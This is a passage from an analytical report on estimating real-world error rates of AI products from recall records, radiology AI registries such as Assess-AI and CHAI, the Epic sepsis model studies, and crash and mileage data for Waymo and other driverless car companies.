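Researchers would have to examine the devices themselves to separate severity from detection. They could recheck equal numbers of randomly chosen results from recalled devices and from similar devices that were not recalled, using the versions sold before the recall. The recalled devices should have a higher error rate if severity is the reason, and about the same rate if detection is.

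Some faults lead to recalls but never appear in adverse event reports. In the Pennsylvania study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reported event, and in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices. A search of MAUDE alone would have missed more than half of the recalled devices in each study.

### What recall records can support

Recalls give a lower bound on the number of defective products. By November 2024, at least 60 of the 950 AI devices had a fault that led to a recall, provided that Lee and colleagues matched the records correctly. The true number is higher if some faults remain undiscovered or if manufacturers fixed them in updates that they did not label as recalls. This bound covers defects of any kind, including cracked handles and loose locks. The bound for defects in the AI itself would be lower, and finding it would require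 reading each notice and counting only the relevant ones.

Recall notices are also useful for identifying the kinds of defect to look for. Another product has had a fault that brought up the wrong patient, so a hospital that installs a program for comparing scans can test for that fault without knowing how often it happened.

Recall dates can show how long faults take to be discovered, although a recall's end date is less informative than its start date. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the AI recalls were still unresolved, close to the 62% that GAO found for recalls of all devices. The FDA often closes a recall many months after the manufacturer has finished the work, so an open recall may concern a fault that no longer exists.

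To estimate the time to detection properly, researchers would need to know when the faulty version went on sale, when the manufacturer discovered the fault, and when the recall began. The FDA already asks manufacturers for the date of discovery, along with the number of devices in distribution and any injuries. The date the faulty version went on sale matters particularly for software. If an update introduces a fault 400 days after clearance and the recall begins on day 458, the manufacturer took at most 58 days to find it, although the published interval would be 458 days.

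## Registries that pool hospital data on AI performance

Adverse event reports and recalls begin when someone notices a fault, but hospitals that use AI to read scans also have records of the many scans on which nobody noticed one. Two American organisations are trying to pool hospitals' data. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and AI companies, plans to publish hospitals' own monitoring results. Unlike MAUDE, Assess-AI has data on how much the AI is used, but it measures how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, which can differ considerably from how often the AI is wrong.

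### What Assess-AI collects and returns

The American College of Radiology (ACR) opened its Assess-AI registry in November 2024. According to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* (2024), the registry is meant to show radiology departments how AI is working in their own practices. For each scan, a hospital sends the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, basic facts about the patient, and technical details of the scan. Software installed at the hospital helps staff remove identifying information first. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list a $500 registration fee and a participation fee of $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations.

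Radiologists write their reports as free text, so the registry uses a large language model to classify each one. For a brain scan, the model receives the report and a question, such as whether the radiologist describes bleeding inside the skull, and outputs "positive" or "negative". The registry then compares this output with the AI's result. The ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has confirmed it.

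Each month, participants get their agreement rate for each AI program, alongside the national rate and the rates of similar facilities. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that a hospital can also break down its results by scanner and software version. If agreement drops, staff can open the scans in question, with the report and the AI's output side by side, and work out which was right.

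The national comparison is easy to misread. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a chart that shows a hospital's agreement rate next to the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. If that interval reflects only the precision of the national rate, it narrows as more hospitals join. With a million scans and 95% agreement, it would run from 94.96% to 95.04%. A hospital with 500 scans could score between 93% and 97% by chance, so nearly every small hospital would fall outside the national interval even if the AI worked equally well everywhere. A fair comparison would use an interval based on the hospital's own number of scans.

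Outsiders can't yet judge how complete the registry is. The ACR's announcement (2026) lists twelve uses of AI that the registry covers, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and spinal fractures, but doesn't give the number of participating hospitals or any agreement rates. The Australian hip registry, by contrast, publishes its coverage and its results by brand.

### CHAI's registry of model cards

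CHAI's registry started as a catalogue of AI products. For each product, the developer fills in a "model card", a standard form that describes its intended use, performance and risks. In 2025 CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare, for its article *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, that hospitals would also report how each product performed on their own patients. They would use the same metrics so that buyers could compare results from different hospitals. Eleven health systems, including the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, were to choose the metrics.

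The catalogue now exists, but there is little sign of the monitoring results. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) dates the first trial version to late 2025 and describes a public registry with model cards and a common way to submit them. CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the registry's guide to its form, explains how to submit and read a card but does not mention results from hospitals. CHAI lists a product if the developer has filled in the card correctly, so a listing tells a buyer what the developer has disclosed. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* points out that someone still has to test the product on local patients. Anderson seems to agree that the gap remains, since he told Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, that proving the tools work is the industry's biggest obstacle.

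If hospitals do start to post results, CHAI will also need to know how each hospital defined an error and how many uses each result is based on, since a sensitivity of 90% could come from 10 patients or 10,000.

### What a disagreement rate says about errors

Suppose an AI program and a radiologist each check the same 1,000 scans for a bleed. They disagree on 60 (6%), and we know from other studies that the radiologist is wrong on at most 30 (3%). How often is the AI wrong?

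In the best case for the AI, the radiologist's 30 errors are all among the 60 disagreements. The AI is then right on those 30 scans and wrong on the other 30, so its error rate is 3%. In the worst case, the AI is wrong on all 60 disagreements, and both are wrong on another 30 scans where they agree. The AI has then made 90 errors, or 9%. In general, for a yes-or-no question,

**AI error rate = d + r − 2b**

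where d is the disagreement rate, r is the radiologist's error rate, and b is the share of scans on which the two disagree and the radiologist is wrong. Since b can't be below zero or above r, the AI's error rate must lie between d − r and d + r (if r is smaller than d).

A faint bleed is hard for both the AI and the radiologist to see, so they sometimes make the same mistake. These shared errors don't show up as disagreements, so the AI's true error rate is higher than an estimate that assumes the two make mistakes independently. With a radiologist error rate of 3%, that estimate would be (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.03), or 3.2%, close to the bottom of the range.

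The more dangerous of two AI programs can have the higher overall rate of agreement with radiologists. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the radiologist is always right. Program A misses 25 bleeds and raises 10 false alarms, while program B misses 2 and raises 58. Program A agrees with the radiologist on 96.5% of scans and program B on 94%, even though A misses half of the bleeds. An analyst therefore needs separate agreement rates for scans on which the radiologist reported a bleed and for those on which the radiologist did not.

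### When the radiologist has seen the AI's answer

The bound from 3% to 9% depends on knowing the radiologist's error rate, which the AI can change. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, studied 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used a commercial bleed detector. The radiologists could see the AI's result while they dictated their reports. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this as incorporation bias, meaning that the result under test influenced the standard used to judge it.

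Suppose the AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist who works alone is wrong on 20 others. They disagree on 80 scans, so the bound on the AI's error rate is 6% to 10%, which includes the true rate of 6%. Now suppose the radiologist sees the AI's answers first, accepts 40 of its mistakes, and avoids 10 of her own with its help. They now disagree on only 30 scans, and she is wrong on 50. An analyst who still assumes that she errs on 2% of scans would put the AI's error rate between 1% and 5%, although it is still 6%.

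Even an analyst who knew the new error rate of 5% would get a range of 2% to 8%, wider than the original. The AI's apparent improvement comes entirely from radiologists trusting it more, and the effect would be largest in hospitals where they trust it most. To avoid this, some radiologists have to read a sample of scans without seeing the AI's result.

But radiologists sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) examined a different bleed detector on 332,809 scans from 37 practices and had radiologists recheck 200 of them. The original radiologists, who had the AI's help, had detected 93.6% of the bleeds. Flanders and colleagues describe the 200 as a random sample of the scans the AI had flagged. If so, the AI had correctly flagged the bleeds that the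 radiologists missed, and a registry would have counted those correct flags as errors. Such a sample also can't show how many bleeds the AI missed.

### Errors in reading the reports

The language model can also misread reports. If it misreads up to 2% of them, the range in the first example widens from 3%–9% to 1%–11%.

It is unclear how often this happens. In the study by Rohren and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 Turbo was right every time it classified a report as describing a bleed, and 98.8% of the time when it classified one as not describing a bleed. Results were much worse in the study by Flanders and colleagues, where the best freely available model recognised 85% of the reports that described a bleed, and 22% of the reports it labelled positive did not describe one. Several models mistook swelling of the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. But Flanders and colleagues mostly checked reports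 on which the AI and the language models disagreed, which are likely to be harder, so their figures probably understate performance on ordinary reports. Of the 1,726 reports they checked, 236 (14%) were too vague or incomplete for even a radiologist to classify. For instance, a report that only mentions "no change" can't be classified without the previous report.

The choice of language model can also make an AI program look better or worse. Flanders and colleagues scored the same bleed detector on the same scans four times, using GPT-4o alone and three combinations of models to read the reports. The scores ranged from 0.522 to 0.571, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o alone gave a significantly lower score than any of the combinations. If a registry switched language models, agreement could shift at every hospital in the same month. The ACR tests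 and monitors its language models, but it would also need to rerun old reports through each new one to keep the trend comparable.

### The Epic sepsis model: checking predictions against outcomes

A study can judge an AI system by what later happened to patients, without relying on a radiologist's opinion. The best-known example concerns a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered the model, which recalculated each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, though little independent evidence on its accuracy was available.

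*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The study used clinical criteria and diagnosis codes to identify every stay with sepsis, regardless of the model's score. The table uses an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

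| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the hospital stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Its area under the curve, the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Random scoring would give 0.5, and Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

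Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. Tuning the threshold would change the table, since a lower threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms. The area under the curve takes every possible threshold into account, so tuning the threshold would not change it, though retraining the model on local patients might.

Incident reports had not revealed these weaknesses because individual errors seemed routine. When the model missed a case, doctors saw a patient with sepsis, which happens in every hospital, and they learned to ignore false alarms as a nuisance. As with the badly calibrated programs discussed earlier, the failure was visible only in aggregate. The Michigan team found it by starting from all the hospital stays and checking the outcome of each.

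If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops full sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. A model's predictions may also rely on signs that doctors already suspect an illness, such as the tests they have ordered. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied about 77,000 more stays at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to roughly 0.5 when the team kept only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, so much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from such signs. In radiology the problem is the reverse, because the AI's answer can influence the doctor who sees it.

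A tool with low accuracy can still be useful. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's model for half of the patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. A mediocre model may help more when a pharmacist follows up each alert than when a busy doctor only sees a warning on a screen.

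In 2022 Epic revised the model and, as the health news site STAT reported, recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. This may well improve the model, but the results from Michigan no longer describe what other hospitals use. Once each hospital trains its own copy, a registry would have to track each one separately, because they are different models that share the name "the Epic sepsis model".

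### Who takes part, and what changes between hospitals

Both registries are voluntary, and hospitals with good AI oversight are probably the most likely to join. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. If hospitals in a registry read 200,000 scans with 4% disagreement, and hospitals outside it read 800,000 with 8%, the registry's "national" rate would be 4%, but the rate for the whole country would be 7.2%.

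The same program can also perform differently between hospitals. Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others, though the exact figure is uncertain because only 200 scans were rechecked. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) reports that another bleed detector had lower sensitivity and specificity at a Danish hospital than in earlier studies.

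The share of a program's alarms that are correct also depends on how common the condition is, even if the program and scanner stay the same. Take a detector that finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the other scans. If 40% of scans show a bleed, as might happen in a test set built for regulatory approval, 92% of its alarms are correct, but if only 5% of scans show one, that falls to 49%. Coombs and colleagues mention this as a common surprise for hospitals. The registry helps explain it by showing how common the condition is at each site.

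Pooled data are probably most useful for tracing a change in performance to its cause. If a hospital installs a new version of its AI program and upgrades its scanners in the same week, and agreement then falls, it can't tell from its own data which change was responsible. If other hospitals installed the same version on their old scanners and saw no fall, the scanner upgrade is the more likely cause. This works only if every record includes the version number and hospitals also count the scans that the AI failed to process. Flanders and colleagues did not have a count of those scans, so their study could not measure how often this simple kind of failure occurred.

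Errors that emerge only later are harder for a registry to catch. A small bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed may show up on another scan the next day, and a missed cancer may show up a year later. Assess-AI would record both cases as agreement because it compares the AI's result with the original radiology report. It also removes patients' identities to protect privacy, which makes it difficult to link a scan to a later diagnosis. Each hospital keeps the key that matches its records to patients, so it could link them itself and send the registry only a corrected result.

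### The dispute over the FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources people relied on, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results.

Device industry groups replied that existing quality rules, which make manufacturers investigate complaints and correct defects, are enough. Those rules work for faults that users notice, but weaknesses like those of the Epic model would produce few complaints. The American Hospital Association asked for duties that depend on a device's risk and for help with the cost, especially for small and rural hospitals. Its concern is reasonable, because without help, a hospital that can't afford to monitor AI might stop using it or complete the paperwork without really monitoring it. A risk-based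 rule should consider how easily people can spot a device's errors as well as how much harm each error does.

Others favour systematic monitoring. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to provide it. Vendors could spread the cost over all their customers, but they would then be evaluating their own products. The ACR also has an interest in the question because it sells a monitoring service. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, continuous monitoring is not compulsory in radiology, and one long-term aim of Assess-AI is to influence legislation on it.

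The FDA has continued to consult and has begun some preparatory work, but none of this requires anyone to measure an error rate. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after sale among other topics. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the agency included AI in its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). In November the head of ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, said that the FDA had hired it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and its head gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

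### From a disagreement rate to an error rate

For now, Assess-AI yields a disagreement rate. It can also serve as a drift alarm, which signals that something has changed but not what. Such an alarm can work without radiologists' reports. For example, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily sepsis alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals as COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The rise was a good reason to investigate, but the alert count alone could not show whether the model was failing or the patients were sicker. CHAI's registry will not provide a rate or an alarm until it includes hospitals' results.

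A registry like Assess-AI could estimate an AI's error rate with a fairly modest audit. Suppose it holds 100,000 scans, and the AI and the original report disagree on 6,000 of them and agree on 94,000. Experts who can't see either answer reread a random 300 of the disagreements and a random 1,000 of the agreements, checking later scans where they exist. They find the AI wrong on 180 of the disagreements (60%) and 10 of the agreements (1%). Scaled up, that is 3,600 errors among the disagreements and 940 among the agreements, which gives an error rate of about 4.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.9% to 5.4%, for the hospitals and AI versions in the sample.

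Hospitals are most likely to skip reviewing the agreements. Assess-AI's review tool is designed for disagreements, which is sensible for a department that wants to fix problems quickly. In this example, though, reviewing every disagreement would still miss about a fifth of the AI's errors.

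## Crash reports and mileage for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars should be among the easiest AI systems to estimate a failure rate for, because a car crash is much easier to notice than a misread scan and distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. In the United States, companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but they don't have to report their mileage. Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's rate is far lower, and the difference remains after several checks. The public data aren't enough to estimate a similar rate for other companies, or for failures that don't end in a crash.

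### What the Standing General Order collects

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to find defects in automated vehicles. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control to a person at the last moment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines.

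| Result of the crash | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | Both | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle towed away | Automated driving only | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Automated driving only | The 15th of the next month |
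| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | The 15th of the next month |

A company must report a crash once it learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it disputes the account. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The operator of a driverless taxi also owns the car and its sensors, so it probably reports close to 100% of serious crashes.

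The share of crashes that get reported is likely to be much lower for driver-assistance systems than for self-driving cars, because most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and that manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because they learn of more.

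The current rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before that, companies had to report any contact that caused even slight damage, and two companies often had to report the same crash. The amendment added the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reports, and ended the monthly report for companies with nothing to report. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't mean that the cars became safer.

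NHTSA's crash-reporting order provides a fairly complete count of serious driverless crashes, but it doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Crash rates therefore can't be calculated from the order's data alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and parts of the crash description confidential.

### How Waymo calculates its rates

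Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its crashes from the reports it files under the order and lists the report numbers so others can check them. For comparison, it uses police crash records and state mileage estimates for human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers.

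A fair comparison needs two sets of crashes that match. Waymo has had to report minor scrapes that drivers wouldn't mention to the police, so it compares only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles as part of a crash.

A fair comparison also uses crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both human drivers and self-driving cars. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Every crash that involves a Waymo car adds a crashed vehicle to Waymo's count. A fleet as safe as human drivers would therefore have a rate of 3.3, but it would look almost 80% more dangerous if an analyst compared it with the human rate of 1.9 crashes.

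The next adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 75% of its driving downtown and crashes 3 times per million miles looks slightly worse than that average. But human drivers who drove in the same places as the taxis would crash 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5, times per million miles, so the fleet is 40% better. Waymo does this for many small areas:

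**benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ**

where w is the share of Waymo's miles in an area and h is the human crash rate there.

Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes by human drivers that are never reported to the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Police records would then contain only 68% of them, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It applies this correction only to the benchmark for crashes with any injury.

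| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These rates imply about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo's research programme, used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction for collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

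### Two checks on the rates

The serious-injury rate of 0.01 per million miles is based on very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer than the human benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The 95% Poisson interval for 3 events is 0.6 to 8.8, or roughly 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, so the true rate could be nearly three times the published one. But the top of the interval is still about 85% below the human rate of 0.21, so chance does not explain the difference.

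Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate of serious crashes, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

Results for a single city can be much less reliable. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles and human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet with the human crash rate would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta figure is weak evidence of a lower serious-injury rate there.

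The second check is to vary the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark for crashes with any injury falls from 3.77 to 3.77 × 0.68, or 2.56, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a human driver might not report. But the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported is national and has no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. If half of all injury crashes went unreported, the benchmark would be about 5.1 and the reduction 87%. The correction affects the exact percentage, but not the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes. The comparison of airbag deployments uses no correction and also gives a reduction of 82%.

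The 2025 amendment created a small gap in Waymo's data. Waymo states that it must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order exempts some of these crashes. For example, a company need not report a crash in which another car bumps its stationary taxi, does less than $1,000 of damage, and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that needs no hospital treatment. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it has incorporated the rule change into its data. The gap can't affect the airbag figures, because companies must still report every airbag deployment.

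### The Insurance Institute's recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, accounted for underreporting by removing the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than by adjusting the human data. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. For example, General Motors had reported the same crashes as Cruise, the driverless taxi company it owned. Merging the records of each crash left 977 incidents.

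The researchers then read the descriptions and removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also removed two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

For each crash, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. The share was low mainly because the old rules required companies to report every bump.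 In 58% of the crashes the automated car was standing still, and only 14% of those were serious enough to count.

Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The paper's counts also show that the crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are included.

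| Waymo driverless crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after cleaning | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The comparison in the first row is unfair because the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police. But it shows how someone could use the same public files to argue that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

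The middle row depends on the researchers' judgement, which can be partly checked. The company's report noted some police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, the count of 64 leaves out about 49 such crashes. Adding them all would raise the rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

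The results differ a good deal by city. The intervals in the table are Poisson intervals for Waymo's rate.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
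| Austin | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |

(The paper gives 3% for Austin, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%. The difference is due to rounding.)

Two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse there. The San Francisco result is more puzzling because Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes there. The Institute's benchmark is a likely reason, since it covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If dense city streets have more crashes per mile, the Institute's benchmark is too low and the 35% understates the difference. Waymo's benchmark, which adjusts for location within the city, is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the Institute's 1.27. The correction for unreported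 crashes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The mix of cities matters less. Waymo did a third of its driving in the San Francisco area, where human drivers did an eighth of theirs. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and gives a reduction of 67%.

For injury crashes alone, the Institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods treat unreported crashes so differently. But both use Waymo's mileage and reports that Waymo wrote, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

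### Why other companies have no rate

The Institute's 159 crashes included 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. These companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can turn their crash counts into crash rates.

Waymo's record can't be used to estimate other companies' crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which had mileage for both Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often.

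Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crash types. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort crash descriptions from all the reporting companies by type, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes in police records. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

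A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not necessarily mean a lower rate of them, because the share would also fall if the fleet had more crashes of every other kind. The same limit applies to the share of broken pins in the reports on spinal rods.

Jang's result on rear-end crashes comes closer to a measure of driving skill. Every rear-end crash between two cars involves one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars it was 0.12, meaning they struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck. This method uses being struck as a rough measure of exposure, so if driverless cars braked abruptly and caused others to hit them, the ratio would make them look more skilled than they are. Abrupt braking seems unlikely to explain much of the result for Waymo, since the Institute found that other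 vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval just includes no difference. Waymo accounts for 79% of Jang's driverless crashes, so the ratio is weak evidence about smaller companies.

### Mileage, software versions and empty cars

Waymo supplies its own mileage, and nobody outside the company has to audit it. The penalties in the Standing General Order apply to crash reports. Still, only a very large error would erase Waymo's advantage over the benchmark. With 183 injury crashes, Waymo would match even the uncorrected benchmark of 2.56 per million miles only if it had driven about 71 million miles, roughly a quarter of what it claims. If the mileage is right, Waymo would need to have left out about three in four of its injury crashes.

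Insurance claims provide a separate count of harm, because an injured person can make a claim whatever Waymo reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised on Waymo's website, covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo again supplied the mileage.

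Another objection is that the 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles dominate the total. The second point is right, since Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles by the end of January 2025 and the other 79% came in the following 17 months.

But an average can hide a bad version. Suppose Waymo drove 5 million miles with an update that doubled the risk of an injury crash. That would add only about 3 crashes to the 183, too few to notice in the published rate. Waymo says it tests each release before using it on the road. Outsiders can't check the crash rate of each version, partly because a company may ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential.

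Driverless cars also often travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about two-fifths of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction for airbag crashes is just as large. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but it doesn't show how safe passengers are. Measuring that would require the mileage driven with passengers on board.

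The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo's cars, but Teoh and colleagues note that a rate below this average doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". The benchmark also covers only ordinary streets in cities with little snow. Waymo does not yet publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. At the human rate in the Institute's data, about 0.02 per million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is 6.

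### What an incomplete report hides

In October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order (a binding settlement) because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

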